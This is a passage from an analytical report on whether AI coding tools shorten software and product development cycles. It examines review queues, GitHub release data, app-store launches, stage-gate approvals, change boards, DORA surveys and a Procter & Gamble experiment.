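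By contrast, the 90th percentile for pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 63 hours before AI use took off to about 114 hours, then settled at around 73. The share of merged pull requests that received such a comment fell from a peak of 48 percent before the target to 21 percent.

A change in the mix like this can improve the overall figure even if no review becomes faster. Suppose the slowest pull requests all have written comments. If 48 out of every 100 pull requests receive comments, the slowest ten are the slowest fifth of those 48, but if only 21 receive comments, the slowest ten are almost half of them. The cutoff for the slowest tenth therefore falls toward the time an ordinary commented review takes.

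### Sending fewer pull requests to people

By April 2026, the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because there were more developers. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. If reviewers had been even moderately busy before and kept giving each pull request the same attention, the backlog would have kept growing.

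The company avoided this mainly by changing how it reviewed pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically. The table starts from 100 pull requests and combines the growth in volume with the shares that He and colleagues report.

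| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these rough figures, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests, which is not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Almost all the other additional pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

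Wang's remedy for an overloaded check stops the candidates that are not admitted to it. At this company, pull requests that skipped human review still went into the shared code. Automated review shortened the queue by replacing some of the human review. Whether this was an improvement or a loss of protection depends on what the human reviewers would have caught.

The company's records contain only rough evidence on that question. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but total pull requests per developer rose by 1.8 times. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91 to 85 percent.

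Counting reverts misses many faults, because a programmer can repair a fault with a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix, instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times, the most of any type of pull request. Without the company's list of reported faults, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or recent AI-written code. They found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored change than after merging any other change. But the developers were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin, so they may simply have been busier.

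Counting reverts also misses service failures, undiscovered faults, and code that will be hard to change in two years. So the evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. The company could learn more by having people review a random sample of the pull requests that only a machine has checked and counting the serious faults they find.

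This company was also an unusually favourable place for AI coding tools. It set no limit on spending on them, much of its code was new, and its management pushed hard for their use. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The cycle also continues after a merge, since the change may still have to wait for a release date or an approval board before any customer can use it.

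### Figures from a vendor

CircleCI, which sells automated code testing, has published data on thousands of teams. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) compares more than 28 million runs of the company's automated build-and-test processes in September 2025 with runs from the year before. Programmers usually write a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch.

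| Teams, ranked by activity | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15 percent | −7 percent |
| Top 10 percent | +49 percent | +1 percent |
| Top 5 percent | +85 percent | +26 percent |

In a July 2026 update, CircleCI (2026) reported that over the past year the median team's activity had grown 7.7 percent on feature branches and not at all on the main branch. When it presented the original figures in February, CircleCI (2026) called them "concrete evidence" that AI-generated code was piling up in review, testing and integration. The company sells a product it recommends for this problem.

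An overloaded gate between the two branches would produce this gap, but runs are a poor measure of finished changes. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that a run is neither a release to customers nor a completed feature. Extra runs on a feature branch may come from new changes or from repeated attempts at the same change, which agents can make in large numbers. A team may also have fewer runs on its main branch because it merges larger changes less often. In He and colleagues' data, for example, the median pull request nearly doubled in length.

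Even where code piles up, reviewers may not be the cause. CircleCI found that 70.8 percent of runs on the main branch succeeded in the September data, the lowest rate in more than five years, and 76.7 percent in the July update. Teams with so many failures have to repair the shared code before they can safely add to it. Because CircleCI counted runs and did not time reviews, its figures cannot separate changes waiting for a reviewer from changes that had failed their tests or that developers had abandoned.

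## From written code to released software on GitHub and in app stores

A merged change reaches users only when someone releases a new version of the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effect of AI tools through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers who contribute to public projects on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. It compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub introduced in 2022 as Copilot, suggests code while the developer types. A supervised agent such as Claude Code follows written instructions and edits the files itself while the developer watches. An autonomous agent works on a whole task alone and returns a pull request.

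Demirer and colleagues had Copilot usage data from Microsoft and identified users of other tools from traces left in public projects. Claude Code, for instance, automatically reads a file named CLAUDE.md, so they treated the day a developer first saved such a file as the adoption date. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier, and who had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. Without matching on commits, the comparison would overstate the tools' effect, because people often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period. Using developers from a year earlier avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI without leaving a trace, but any other differences between the two years may then be counted as an effect of AI.

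The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed. For autonomous agents, it shows the agent's own output as a percentage of the developer's weekly output before adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
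| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Developers using supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before and made about twice as many commits, but releases rose by only a fifth.

The study's larger headline figures, 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, are sums across the columns (36, 109 and 34 percent for commits, and 10 and 20 percent for releases). Demirer and colleagues never observed a group of developers going from no tools to all three. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the others from people who started using agents in 2025. If many of the later group had never used autocomplete, the sums count some of the gain twice. This is a concern because Agarwal, He and Vasilescu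 (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that agents brought large gains to the open-source projects they studied only where agents were the first visible AI tool. The gains were small or brief where developers already had an AI assistant.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, which are small self-contained blocks of code. To create training examples, they had one language model describe human-written functions in English and another write new versions from the descriptions. According to the published version (2026), AI writes an estimated 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Most of the AI-written code apparently replaced code that people would otherwise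 have written.

That 3.6 percent is a tenth of the effect Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete alone. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developer in quarters with more and less AI use, and they think errors in their detection program lower the estimate. A team that included Demirer and Musolff ran field experiments with autocomplete and found an increase of about 26 percent, closer to the estimate from Demirer and colleagues.

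### Busy developers and a test without AI

The percentages in the table are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who rarely commits counts as much as someone who commits often. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits. In the actual data, supervised agents raised commits by 12 percent among the tenth of developers with the most commits before adoption. Among the tenth with the most releases, releases did not rise. The total number of releases from all the developers combined has therefore probably grown by much less than 20 percent.

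The figures may understate AI's effect on releases. Demirer and colleagues could only calculate a percentage change for developers who had worked on a project with a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes almost nine in ten developers. If AI mainly helps people publish software for the first time, the figures leave out that effect.

To find out how much of the effect comes from adopting any tool during a busy period, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, whose subscribers showed no clear long-run gain in commits. The other was Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run and, like Claude Code, leaves a file in the project. New Docker users changed 183 percent more lines of code, made 23 percent more commits and had 12 percent more releases.

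Docker may have caused some of this itself because it makes software easier to share, so Demirer and colleagues treat its figures as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting those figures still leaves a gain of 86 percent in commits for supervised agents. The paper does not repeat the subtraction for releases. Doing so leaves a gain of about 8 percent, but the margins of error on the two estimates are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The evidence that AI tools greatly increase coding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they increase releases.

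The results also differ by product. Claude Code users made 199 percent more commits and had 29 percent more releases. Users of OpenAI's Codex nearly doubled the commits they made outside the agent's own pull requests, but their number of releases did not change measurably. Different kinds of developers chose the two tools, so these results do not show that one is better at getting software released.

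### A chain with weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with an idea from the economics of growth, that the weakest link limits what the rest can achieve. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Charles Jones later applied similar reasoning to whole economies, in which plenty of one product cannot make up for a shortage of another.

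In the version for software, the lowest layer is writing lines of code. Above it come files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases, and developers build each of these from the one before. Each step above the first needs the output of the layer below plus some effort of its own, such as design, checking or coordination. AI can make a person's effort at a layer more productive, or do the work itself and leave the person to review it. If only the supply from below grows, by a factor A, and the effort at the layer stays the same, the layer's output grows by the factor

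gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight θ (theta) is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when the supply from below rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. Enough extra code can make up for missing review when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. As σ approaches zero, output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

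Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose a single layer has a weight of 0.5 and its supply of code doubles. Two to the power of −3 is 0.125, so the bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.5625. Raising this to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, a 21 percent rise in output. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is multiplied by 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so the first doubling provides 21 of the 26 percentage points that any amount of code could add.

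At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit for unlimited supply is 1 / (1 − θ), where θ is the weight. Amdahl's law gives the same expression for an infinitely fast step, but there θ is the step's share of time. At an elasticity of 0.25, the limit is lower because code and review replace each other less easily.

The estimate comes from autocomplete alone, because that tool helps only with writing lines. Demirer and colleagues fed the 228 percent increase in lines into the formula, used each layer's result as the supply for the next, and looked for the weight and elasticity that best reproduced the other five figures. The best fit was a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 at every layer. The table compares the observed gains with the formula's results at these values.

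| Layer | Autocomplete, observed | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, observed | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | +228% | starting value | +741% | starting value |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

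According to the formula, a tool that only writes lines of code could raise releases by at most 9.4 percent, however fast it was, and autocomplete already comes close to that limit. Supervised agents exceed the formula's prediction at every layer. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later steps, for example by describing a change for the reviewer.

They call the exercise suggestive and the model highly stylised, and the Docker figures support that caution. Docker writes no code, but the gains of its new users shrink in a similar way, from 183 percent for lines to 23 percent for commits and 12 percent for releases. With the same weight and elasticity, the formula turns 183 percent more lines into 29 percent more commits and 9 percent more releases, fairly close to the actual gains. Because the pattern also appears without AI, it is weak evidence of how well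 AI output replaces human effort. The value of 0.25 is better read as an illustration of strong dependence between the steps than as a measurement of it.

The model also has no clock. Its effort at each layer is a fixed amount, and nothing in it waits in a queue.

### More releases or faster ones

Demirer and colleagues counted releases but did not measure how long each one took. For each developer and week, they took the projects the developer had contributed to in the past 12 weeks and counted how many put out a release that week. Suppose a developer contributes to five projects that each release every ten weeks. A 20 percent increase in this count could mean six projects releasing at the old pace, or five releasing every 8.3 weeks. Developers with supervised agents worked on 26 percent more projects in a given week, so the whole increase in releases could come from developers taking part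 in more projects, with each project releasing no faster than before.

Even a shorter interval between releases would not prove that the development cycle is shorter, because a project can release every week while each new feature takes half a year to reach a release.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) mentions an earlier study of Copilot in open-source projects that comes closer to measuring time. That study found higher output and more participants, but also signs that projects took longer to integrate contributions. Reviews also slowed at the company that set out to double its output.

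It is also unclear whether the extra code gets held up, and if so, where. Apart from the agents' own pull requests, Demirer and colleagues collected commits only from projects' main branches, so these commits had already passed any review the project requires. Code stuck in review would be missing from both the commits and the releases, so it cannot explain why commits doubled while releases rose by a fifth. In CircleCI's data, by contrast, the median team was no more active on its main branch than before.

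A simpler explanation is that releases became larger. If a project releases a new version every month and its developers merge twice as many changes, users receive twice as many improvements, but the number of releases stays the same. In the model, final output means the quality of the released software, but the data contain only the number of releases. Comparing the contents of successive releases would show how much of the gap is a real loss.

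Verbose code could explain part of the drop at the earlier stages. Demirer and colleagues accept that it may inflate the figures for lines and files, but argue that it doesn't affect commits, pull requests or releases. They also point out that autocomplete shows the same decline, even though developers accept each suggestion themselves. Lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits. The 109 percent figure is therefore a better starting point than the 741 percent figure for judging how much gets lost.

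The gap may still narrow. The effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, as one would expect if new code takes months to reach users, and the estimates stop at week 30.

Most business software is also missing. Internal GitHub data from November 2025 show that only 24 percent of the people who use GitHub's autonomous agent use it in public projects, while the rest use it only in private ones. Companies often write software for customers or employees who have already asked for it, so they may find users more easily, though getting approval may be harder.

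### When tools reach the later steps

In the weak-link model, a tool that enters late in the chain affects the final result more than an equally powerful one that enters early, because its gain shrinks at fewer layers. Autonomous agents depart from this pattern of shrinking gains. They increased commits by 34 percent but pull requests, which they open themselves, by 72 percent. Those pull requests still have to pass review, so the 72 percent is an increase in work submitted for review.

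Some projects are accepting more AI-written code without human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without visible AI involvement, a share that stayed stable from early 2024. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from around 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. For other AI-written pull requests, the typical gap was 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally. The drop in review may therefore reflect how a small number of very productive people work.

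If reviewers limited how much those projects could release, skipping review should allow more releases. This would count as a gain in the model, although the model cannot measure whether the released software is worse.

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to look for the steps on which people spend too much time and use AI there. He expects AI to help most with steps that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. He also suggests making teams smaller and moving the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The 9.4 percent limit would no longer apply to a company that did this, because the formula assumes that effort at the later layers stays constant.

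### More apps, but no more use

Some of the new software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, excluding large platform owners such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

| Marketplace | New apps or projects |
|---|---|
| Apple App Store | from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026 |
| Google Play | fell to 42,000 a month by January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 in 2026 |
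| Chrome Web Store | from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026 |
| SourceForge | no acceleration |

The timing broadly fits the arrival of agents in early 2025, although the number of new Chrome extensions was already rising in 2024. Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped. SourceForge is an older site for desktop programs, and its developers probably use AI less.

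They then added up the use of each month's new apps over the first three months after launch, measured by downloads on Google Play and Chrome and by the number of ratings on Apple's store, which does not publish downloads. Total use did not rise. It was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 for Apple and Google, and it continued an earlier fall for Chrome. In their summary, they extend this finding to all four marketplaces, but they present results on use for only these three.

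A doubling of new apps with no increase in total use means the average new app attracts half as many users. The apps may be weak. When code becomes easier to write, people publish ideas they would once have dropped, and they may not test and polish them or adapt them to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users are slow to find them because search results and recommendations have limited room and people have limited time to try new apps. In that case, users' attention is the limit, and adding more apps increases competition for it.

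Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether people are slow to discover the new apps or the apps are weak, and each problem would call for a different remedy. Following the same apps for longer would help distinguish them. If discovery is slow, use of the 2025 apps should keep growing well after the third month, and if the apps are weak, people who install them should soon stop using them. Showing a random selection of new apps to more people would be a better test.

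Demirer and colleagues are more confident that consumers have gained little, but they go too far. Total use would not rise if people merely switched to apps that suited them better. They reject this possibility because the share of new apps with almost no audience has grown. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and on Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. But the number of new apps has grown too. If it doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, a third more apps reach ten ratings. Some of those may serve their few users better than anything available earlier. Demirer and colleagues also cite research on Amazon, where new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, but readers still benefited from the wider choice.

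The flat totals are stronger evidence against a large new success, because a single hugely popular app would have visibly raised them. Extra attempts are most valuable when a few results matter far more than the rest, as in Scherer's dartboard, but no such app had appeared by early 2026, about a year after agents became widely available.

### Better models or more practice

Supervised agents increased commits by 90 percent in weeks 11 to 20 and by 109 percent in weeks 21 to 30. Developers may have become better at using the agents, or the underlying models may have improved. Gains from better models would reach all users when a new version comes out, while gains from practice would have to wait until a company's own employees had gained experience.

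Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation. Among developers who took up Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's newest models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who took up Copilot's autocomplete in mid-2022, when the underlying model did not change for months, showed no similar rise.

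He and colleagues found the reverse at the company that doubled its output. Developers' gains increased with the amount of AI-written code they had already accumulated. AI users did not clearly gain more than colleagues without AI after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. Practice here means heavy use, since simply having the tools for longer made little difference. The average gain was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine.

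Neither design can separate the effect of newer models from that of developers' growing experience. Demirer and colleagues chose developers who all started within the same three weeks, so on any later date they all had the same new model and the same number of months' experience. The contrast with autocomplete helps only a little, because developers have less to learn about accepting a suggestion than about handing over a task. The method used by He and colleagues cancels out any benefit of a new model that reached both AI users and non-users. After the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI. The company's logs do not record which model each person used, and productive developers accumulate more AI-written code because they produce more of everything.

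Comparing newcomers with experienced users would help separate the effect of the better model from that of practice. Someone who first used Claude Code in December 2025 had the better model but no practice, while someone who had used it since March had both. If both soon gained equally, the model would be the more likely cause. The cleanest test would randomly assign old and new models to developers with similar experience and track their code changes until they reached users.

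## Approval boards and stage reviews inside companies

In a company, a new product usually needs approval from senior managers several times before it reaches a customer, whereas a developer with a public project on GitHub can release a new version without asking anyone. Many companies organise these approvals with stage-gate, a system that Robert Cooper of McMaster University developed from studies of earlier product launches. Cooper says in *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System* that about 75 percent of product developers in the United States use some form of it.

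The Stage-Gate system divides a project into stages, typically five. According to Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System*, each stage has set tasks, and the gate before it is both a quality check and an investment decision. Stage-Gate, the company behind the trademark, puts senior leaders in charge of the gates. They judge a project's business value, readiness and fit with company priorities, and decide what resources it gets. Agile Brand Guide's *Stage-Gate Process* lists four possible decisions: continue the project, kill it, put it on hold or "recycle" it by sending it back for more work.

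Because managers can send projects back, better preparation can shorten a cycle even if it takes as long as before. Suppose each round at a gate takes eight weeks, including the work and the wait for a meeting, and managers send back 30 percent of projects each time. A project that passes all five gates then needs an average of 1.43 rounds at each, or 57 weeks in total. If AI tools improve the proposals enough that managers send back only 10 percent, the total falls to 44 weeks.

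Annual budgets, like scheduled reviews, can make a project wait for a fixed date. Suppose a project passes its gate in March and now needs $2 million for production equipment, but the company settled this year's spending last autumn. Unless the company cancels another project, this one must wait until January for the money, even if it passes the gate a month earlier. Companies can avoid this delay by setting aside part of the budget for projects that have yet to pass their gates.

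Approving every good proposal can also delay projects. InnovationManagement's *Dr. Robert G. Cooper* describes "pipeline gridlock", in which a company has so many projects under way that each is short of resources. Suppose a team has three projects, each with four months of work. If it does them one after another, they finish after 4, 8 and 12 months. If it divides its time equally among them, all three finish after 12 months. The average time to finish rises from 8 months to 12, with no extra output. When proposals take less work to prepare, it is easier to approve too many at once.

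### How long product development takes

The Product Development and Management Association (PDMA) regularly surveys companies about how they develop products. It separates "radical" products, which are new to the world, from "more innovative" ones, such as a new product line or the next generation of an existing product. PDMA's *Introduction to the Survey* counts improvements, cost reductions and repositioning of existing products as "incremental".

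*Best practices in new product development* (2023) compares five of these surveys since 1995. Cycle times fell for radical and significant innovations but stayed the same for incremental ones. The share of new products that succeeded did not change. The last survey, with 651 companies in 37 countries, dates from 2021, so companies were already shortening their larger projects before generative AI was in general use. A company that reports faster development since adopting AI may partly be continuing this trend.

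Older software tools probably helped shorten product development. PDMA's *The Best vs. the Rest* reports that most of the time saved between 2004 and 2012 came from development activities, and that engineering and design tools contributed. The front end, where companies choose and define a product before developing it, took about as long as before. PDMA suggests that companies had probably already shortened incremental projects as far as they could. Such projects may instead contain little development work to speed up, so that approvals take a larger share of the time.

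Data that separated work from waiting would help decide between these explanations, but PDMA's table gives only weeks per activity. In the car maker's model, an engineering change spent about nine tenths of its time waiting. That change was one small correction among the thousands of tasks in developing a new car, so the share for a whole product could be quite different.

### Outside approval of software changes

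Some companies also review software changes at the end of development, when a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that wrote the change, decides whether it may go live. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals about these boards.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that teams needing outside approval took longer to get changes into use, released less often and recovered from failures more slowly. Their changes failed about as often as those of other teams. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar results from the 2019 survey, which found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with fewer failures. DORA thinks slow approval may even cause failures, because teams save up changes and release them in large batches. If AI tools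 double the number of changes and the board still meets every two weeks, each batch will be twice as large.

A survey can't show whether the boards caused the slow delivery. A bank may both release slowly and have a board because its systems are old and fragile. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, so teams with boards may have started with more failures than other teams. If they did, an equal failure rate now would mean that the boards had helped. A company could find out by randomly assigning its low-risk changes to either board review or a colleague's review alone.

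Team Topologies also quotes a review that found that boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected none in 2019. The review questions whether boards are an effective control, but a board with a high approval rate can still be useful. Suppose five in every hundred changes would fail and the board rejects ten. Those ten could include all five failures, or, if the board chooses no better than chance, half a failure on average. Teams may also correct or withdraw weak changes because they know the board will review them. A board that never rejects anything is worth the delay only if it has this deterrent effect.

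The evidence is stronger against sending every change to a board than against approval in general. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that managing changes well is associated with more reliable services, but sending all changes to a board is unrelated to reliability, business results or failure rates. DORA recommends that colleagues review changes during development, with automated tests to catch faults, and that boards focus on coordination and decisions about business risk. At companies that follow this advice, changes wait for a colleague's review instead of a scheduled board meeting. AI-written code can overload those reviewers too, as it threatened to do at the company that doubled its pull requests.

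### AI use, speed and stability

DORA also asked about AI in the survey for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025. Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, reports nearly 5,000 respondents, 90 percent of whom used AI, though one edition of DORA's report says 95 percent. The year before, teams that used more AI had tended to deliver software more slowly. According to TechTarget, that link had disappeared by 2025, but the link between AI use and unstable releases remained. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up the result as better throughput, "often at the cost of stability".

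At least 90 percent of DORA's respondents use AI, and the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways, so comparing the two groups reveals little. DORA has to compare heavier and lighter use instead, but well-run teams may both use AI more and deliver faster, even if AI isn't the cause of their speed. DORA's own explanation is that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If so, the same tool could shorten one company's cycle and slow another's, and an average across companies would hide both effects.

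The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), citing a 2026 DORA report on the financial return on AI, reports that AI use is associated with more coding tasks per team and faster cycle times, but also with 242 percent more incidents per pull request and nearly 60 percent more incidents a month. If both incident figures were calculated from the same teams' totals, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, even though teams took on more coding tasks, because incidents per pull request rose to 3.42 times their old level and total incidents to only 1.6 times. The figures may instead come from different samples, or from averages that give small teams as much weight as large ones.

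The blog post also gives a more modest figure, a rise from 5 to 6 percent in the share of changes that cause a failure. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 changes a month and now makes 150 would go from five failures a month to nine. An online shop might accept four more failures in return for 50 more changes, but a bank might not.

These surveys also cover only part of a product's development cycle. DORA usually measures delivery speed from when a programmer saves a finished change to when the change is in use. This leaves out the months managers spend deciding whether to build the product.

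### New product ideas at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, covers those early months. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran one-day online workshops with 791 of the company's professionals between May and July 2024. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as is usual in the company at this stage. Experts then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

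| Who wrote the proposal | Quality, in standard deviations above individuals without AI | Share rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. The difference between pairs with and without AI was small enough that it could be due to chance. The same is true of every difference in the last column except the one between pairs with AI and individuals without it.

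Dell'Acqua and colleagues also originally reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4 percent less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI 12.7 percent less. The journal version omits these figures from its main text. Even if the task had taken eight hours, a 16.4 percent saving would be an hour and 19 minutes, which is hardly noticeable in a cycle that may last a year or more.

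The larger potential saving is in staff. If one person with AI can replace a pair, the same employees can write twice as many proposals of similar quality. But individuals with AI wrote proposals averaging 886 words, compared with 412 for pairs without it. A committee that received twice as many proposals at the longer length would have 4.3 times as much to read.

The participants could have reduced this load by sending only their best ideas, but AI did not help them choose. Everyone wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time and participants with AI about 37 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. The ideas written with AI were better on average, so the chosen ones were still better. The researchers deliberately fixed the number at five to exclude any benefit from generating more ideas. They also found that proposals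 written with AI resembled one another more, which reduces the value of sending many of them to a committee.

Procter & Gamble's executives complained that it was hard to find a time when people from both departments could meet. An employee who can use AI to prepare a sound proposal alone doesn't have to wait for that meeting, which could save days, compared with the hour saved by faster writing. The experiment could not measure this benefit because the researchers had already arranged the meetings in the workshops.

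The experts rated proposals written with AI as more novel and more commercially promising, but no more feasible. The researchers did not follow the proposals through later stage reviews. If feasibility problems stop most projects later on, better initial ideas will do little to increase the number of products that reach the market. The participants also had little practice using the models, which dated from 2024 and were much weaker than current ones.

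### What manufacturers have timed

Companies and consultants make larger claims. Cooper (2023) writes that early adopters of AI often cut development times by 50 percent. He cites General Electric, which halved design times for turbines. Engineers used to need two days to compute the airflow around one blade design. With a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the full calculation, they can now evaluate a million designs in 15 minutes.

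By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if airflow analysis used to take about half of the design time. But only the design time was halved. Somebody still has to build and test the turbine, and Cooper's example does not include a time for that.

A *Wall Street Journal* report on the paint maker PPG and the manufacturer 3M describes AI as speeding up product creation. According to NAM's summary of the report, *Manufacturers Use AI to Boost Efficiency*, PPG asked AI for a fast-drying clear coat for vehicles and got a formula that cut drying time in half. Drying time is a property of the paint and is unrelated to how long PPG took to develop it. The 3M example, a sanding disc that collects dust better, also concerns product quality.

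PPG's tools may well have shortened the search for a formula. Chemical Processing's *How PPG Is Using AI to Crack Coatings Formulation* explains that models trained on the company's past results generate thousands of formulas at once, and chemists narrow them down. Three of the four candidates from the clear coat project met the specification. The article credits Knowledge Navigator, a system PPG launched in October 2025. But PPG (2025) announced the clear coat on 7 May 2025, so the formula must have come from earlier tools. The company had spent several years building its models of existing products. If that work counts toward the first clear coat, its development cycle was long, but later projects can reuse the models, and a second clear coat is already under way. PPG says in Coatings World that the models reduce the number of laboratory rounds but do not replace physical tests.

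The chemical company DyStar had spent almost a year on a new defoamer, an additive that prevents foam, and had made little progress. PCI, a trade magazine, reports that the company had some very strong candidates within four months of its chemist starting to use a customised GPT. The chemist may also have benefited from knowing which structures had failed in the first year. The four-month figure covers only the search for candidates and excludes the time needed to develop a product that customers accept.

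The fast-food chain Wendy's instead simplified the approval process itself. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference presentation about the project, describes how Wendy's and Google Cloud identified the change advisory board as the main constraint on software delivery. The presentation reports faster releases of higher quality after the change, but the people who ran the project are judging their own success, and Google Cloud also runs the research that recommends such reforms. Still, they looked for the constraint first and then removed it, whereas the manufacturers' examples start from a step that AI does well.

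### What a gate can save

Wendy's could simplify its board because most software changes are easy to undo. A company can't easily undo building a factory for a product that nobody buys, so a review that stops such a project early can be worth a considerable delay. Suppose a company has ten proposals, three of which would succeed and earn $30 million each. Investigating a proposal costs $1 million, and developing it costs another $10 million.

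| Decision after the investigation | Projects developed | Successes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop everything | 10 | 3 | −$20 million |
| Gate passes 90% of good and 30% of bad projects | 4.8 | 2.7 | $23 million |
| Gate passes 90% of good and 10% of bad projects | 3.4 | 2.7 | $37 million |

The first gate improves the result by $43 million, although it wrongly stops one good project in ten. The company would do better without the gate only if waiting for the decision cost each successful product more than about $16 million, which is over half of what the product earns.

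The last row shows the effect of better evidence, which is where cheap prototypes could help most. Managers who can try a working model are likely to reject more bad projects than managers who have only read a description, and the company could use the freed staff to consider more proposals. If it considered 15 instead of ten, it would develop about five projects, roughly as many as with the weaker gate, and expect four successes instead of 2.7. The additional proposals lead to more successes here because the gate is more accurate.

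Earlier prototypes can also bring decisions forward. If a team used to build its first prototype in the eight weeks after a gate and can now bring one to that gate, managers could make the decisions for that gate and the next at one meeting. The project would save the eight weeks and the wait for a second meeting. This works only if managers can use the prototype to make the second decision. They can use a simulated paint to choose which formulas to test, but they still need the test results before they pay for production.

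## Grant applications and scientific papers

An academic research project usually needs approval from a funder before it begins and from a journal or conference after it ends. Language models can draft the documents for both. But a researcher who can write an application in a week instead of a month can also write four in a month, and reviewers have no more time to judge them than before.

### One application at the NIH

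The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, accepts new applications for its standard project grant, the R01, on three dates a year. A panel of scientists scores each application, an advisory council considers it, and the institute that would fund the project makes the final decision. The table shows the timetable from NIH's *Standard Due Dates*.

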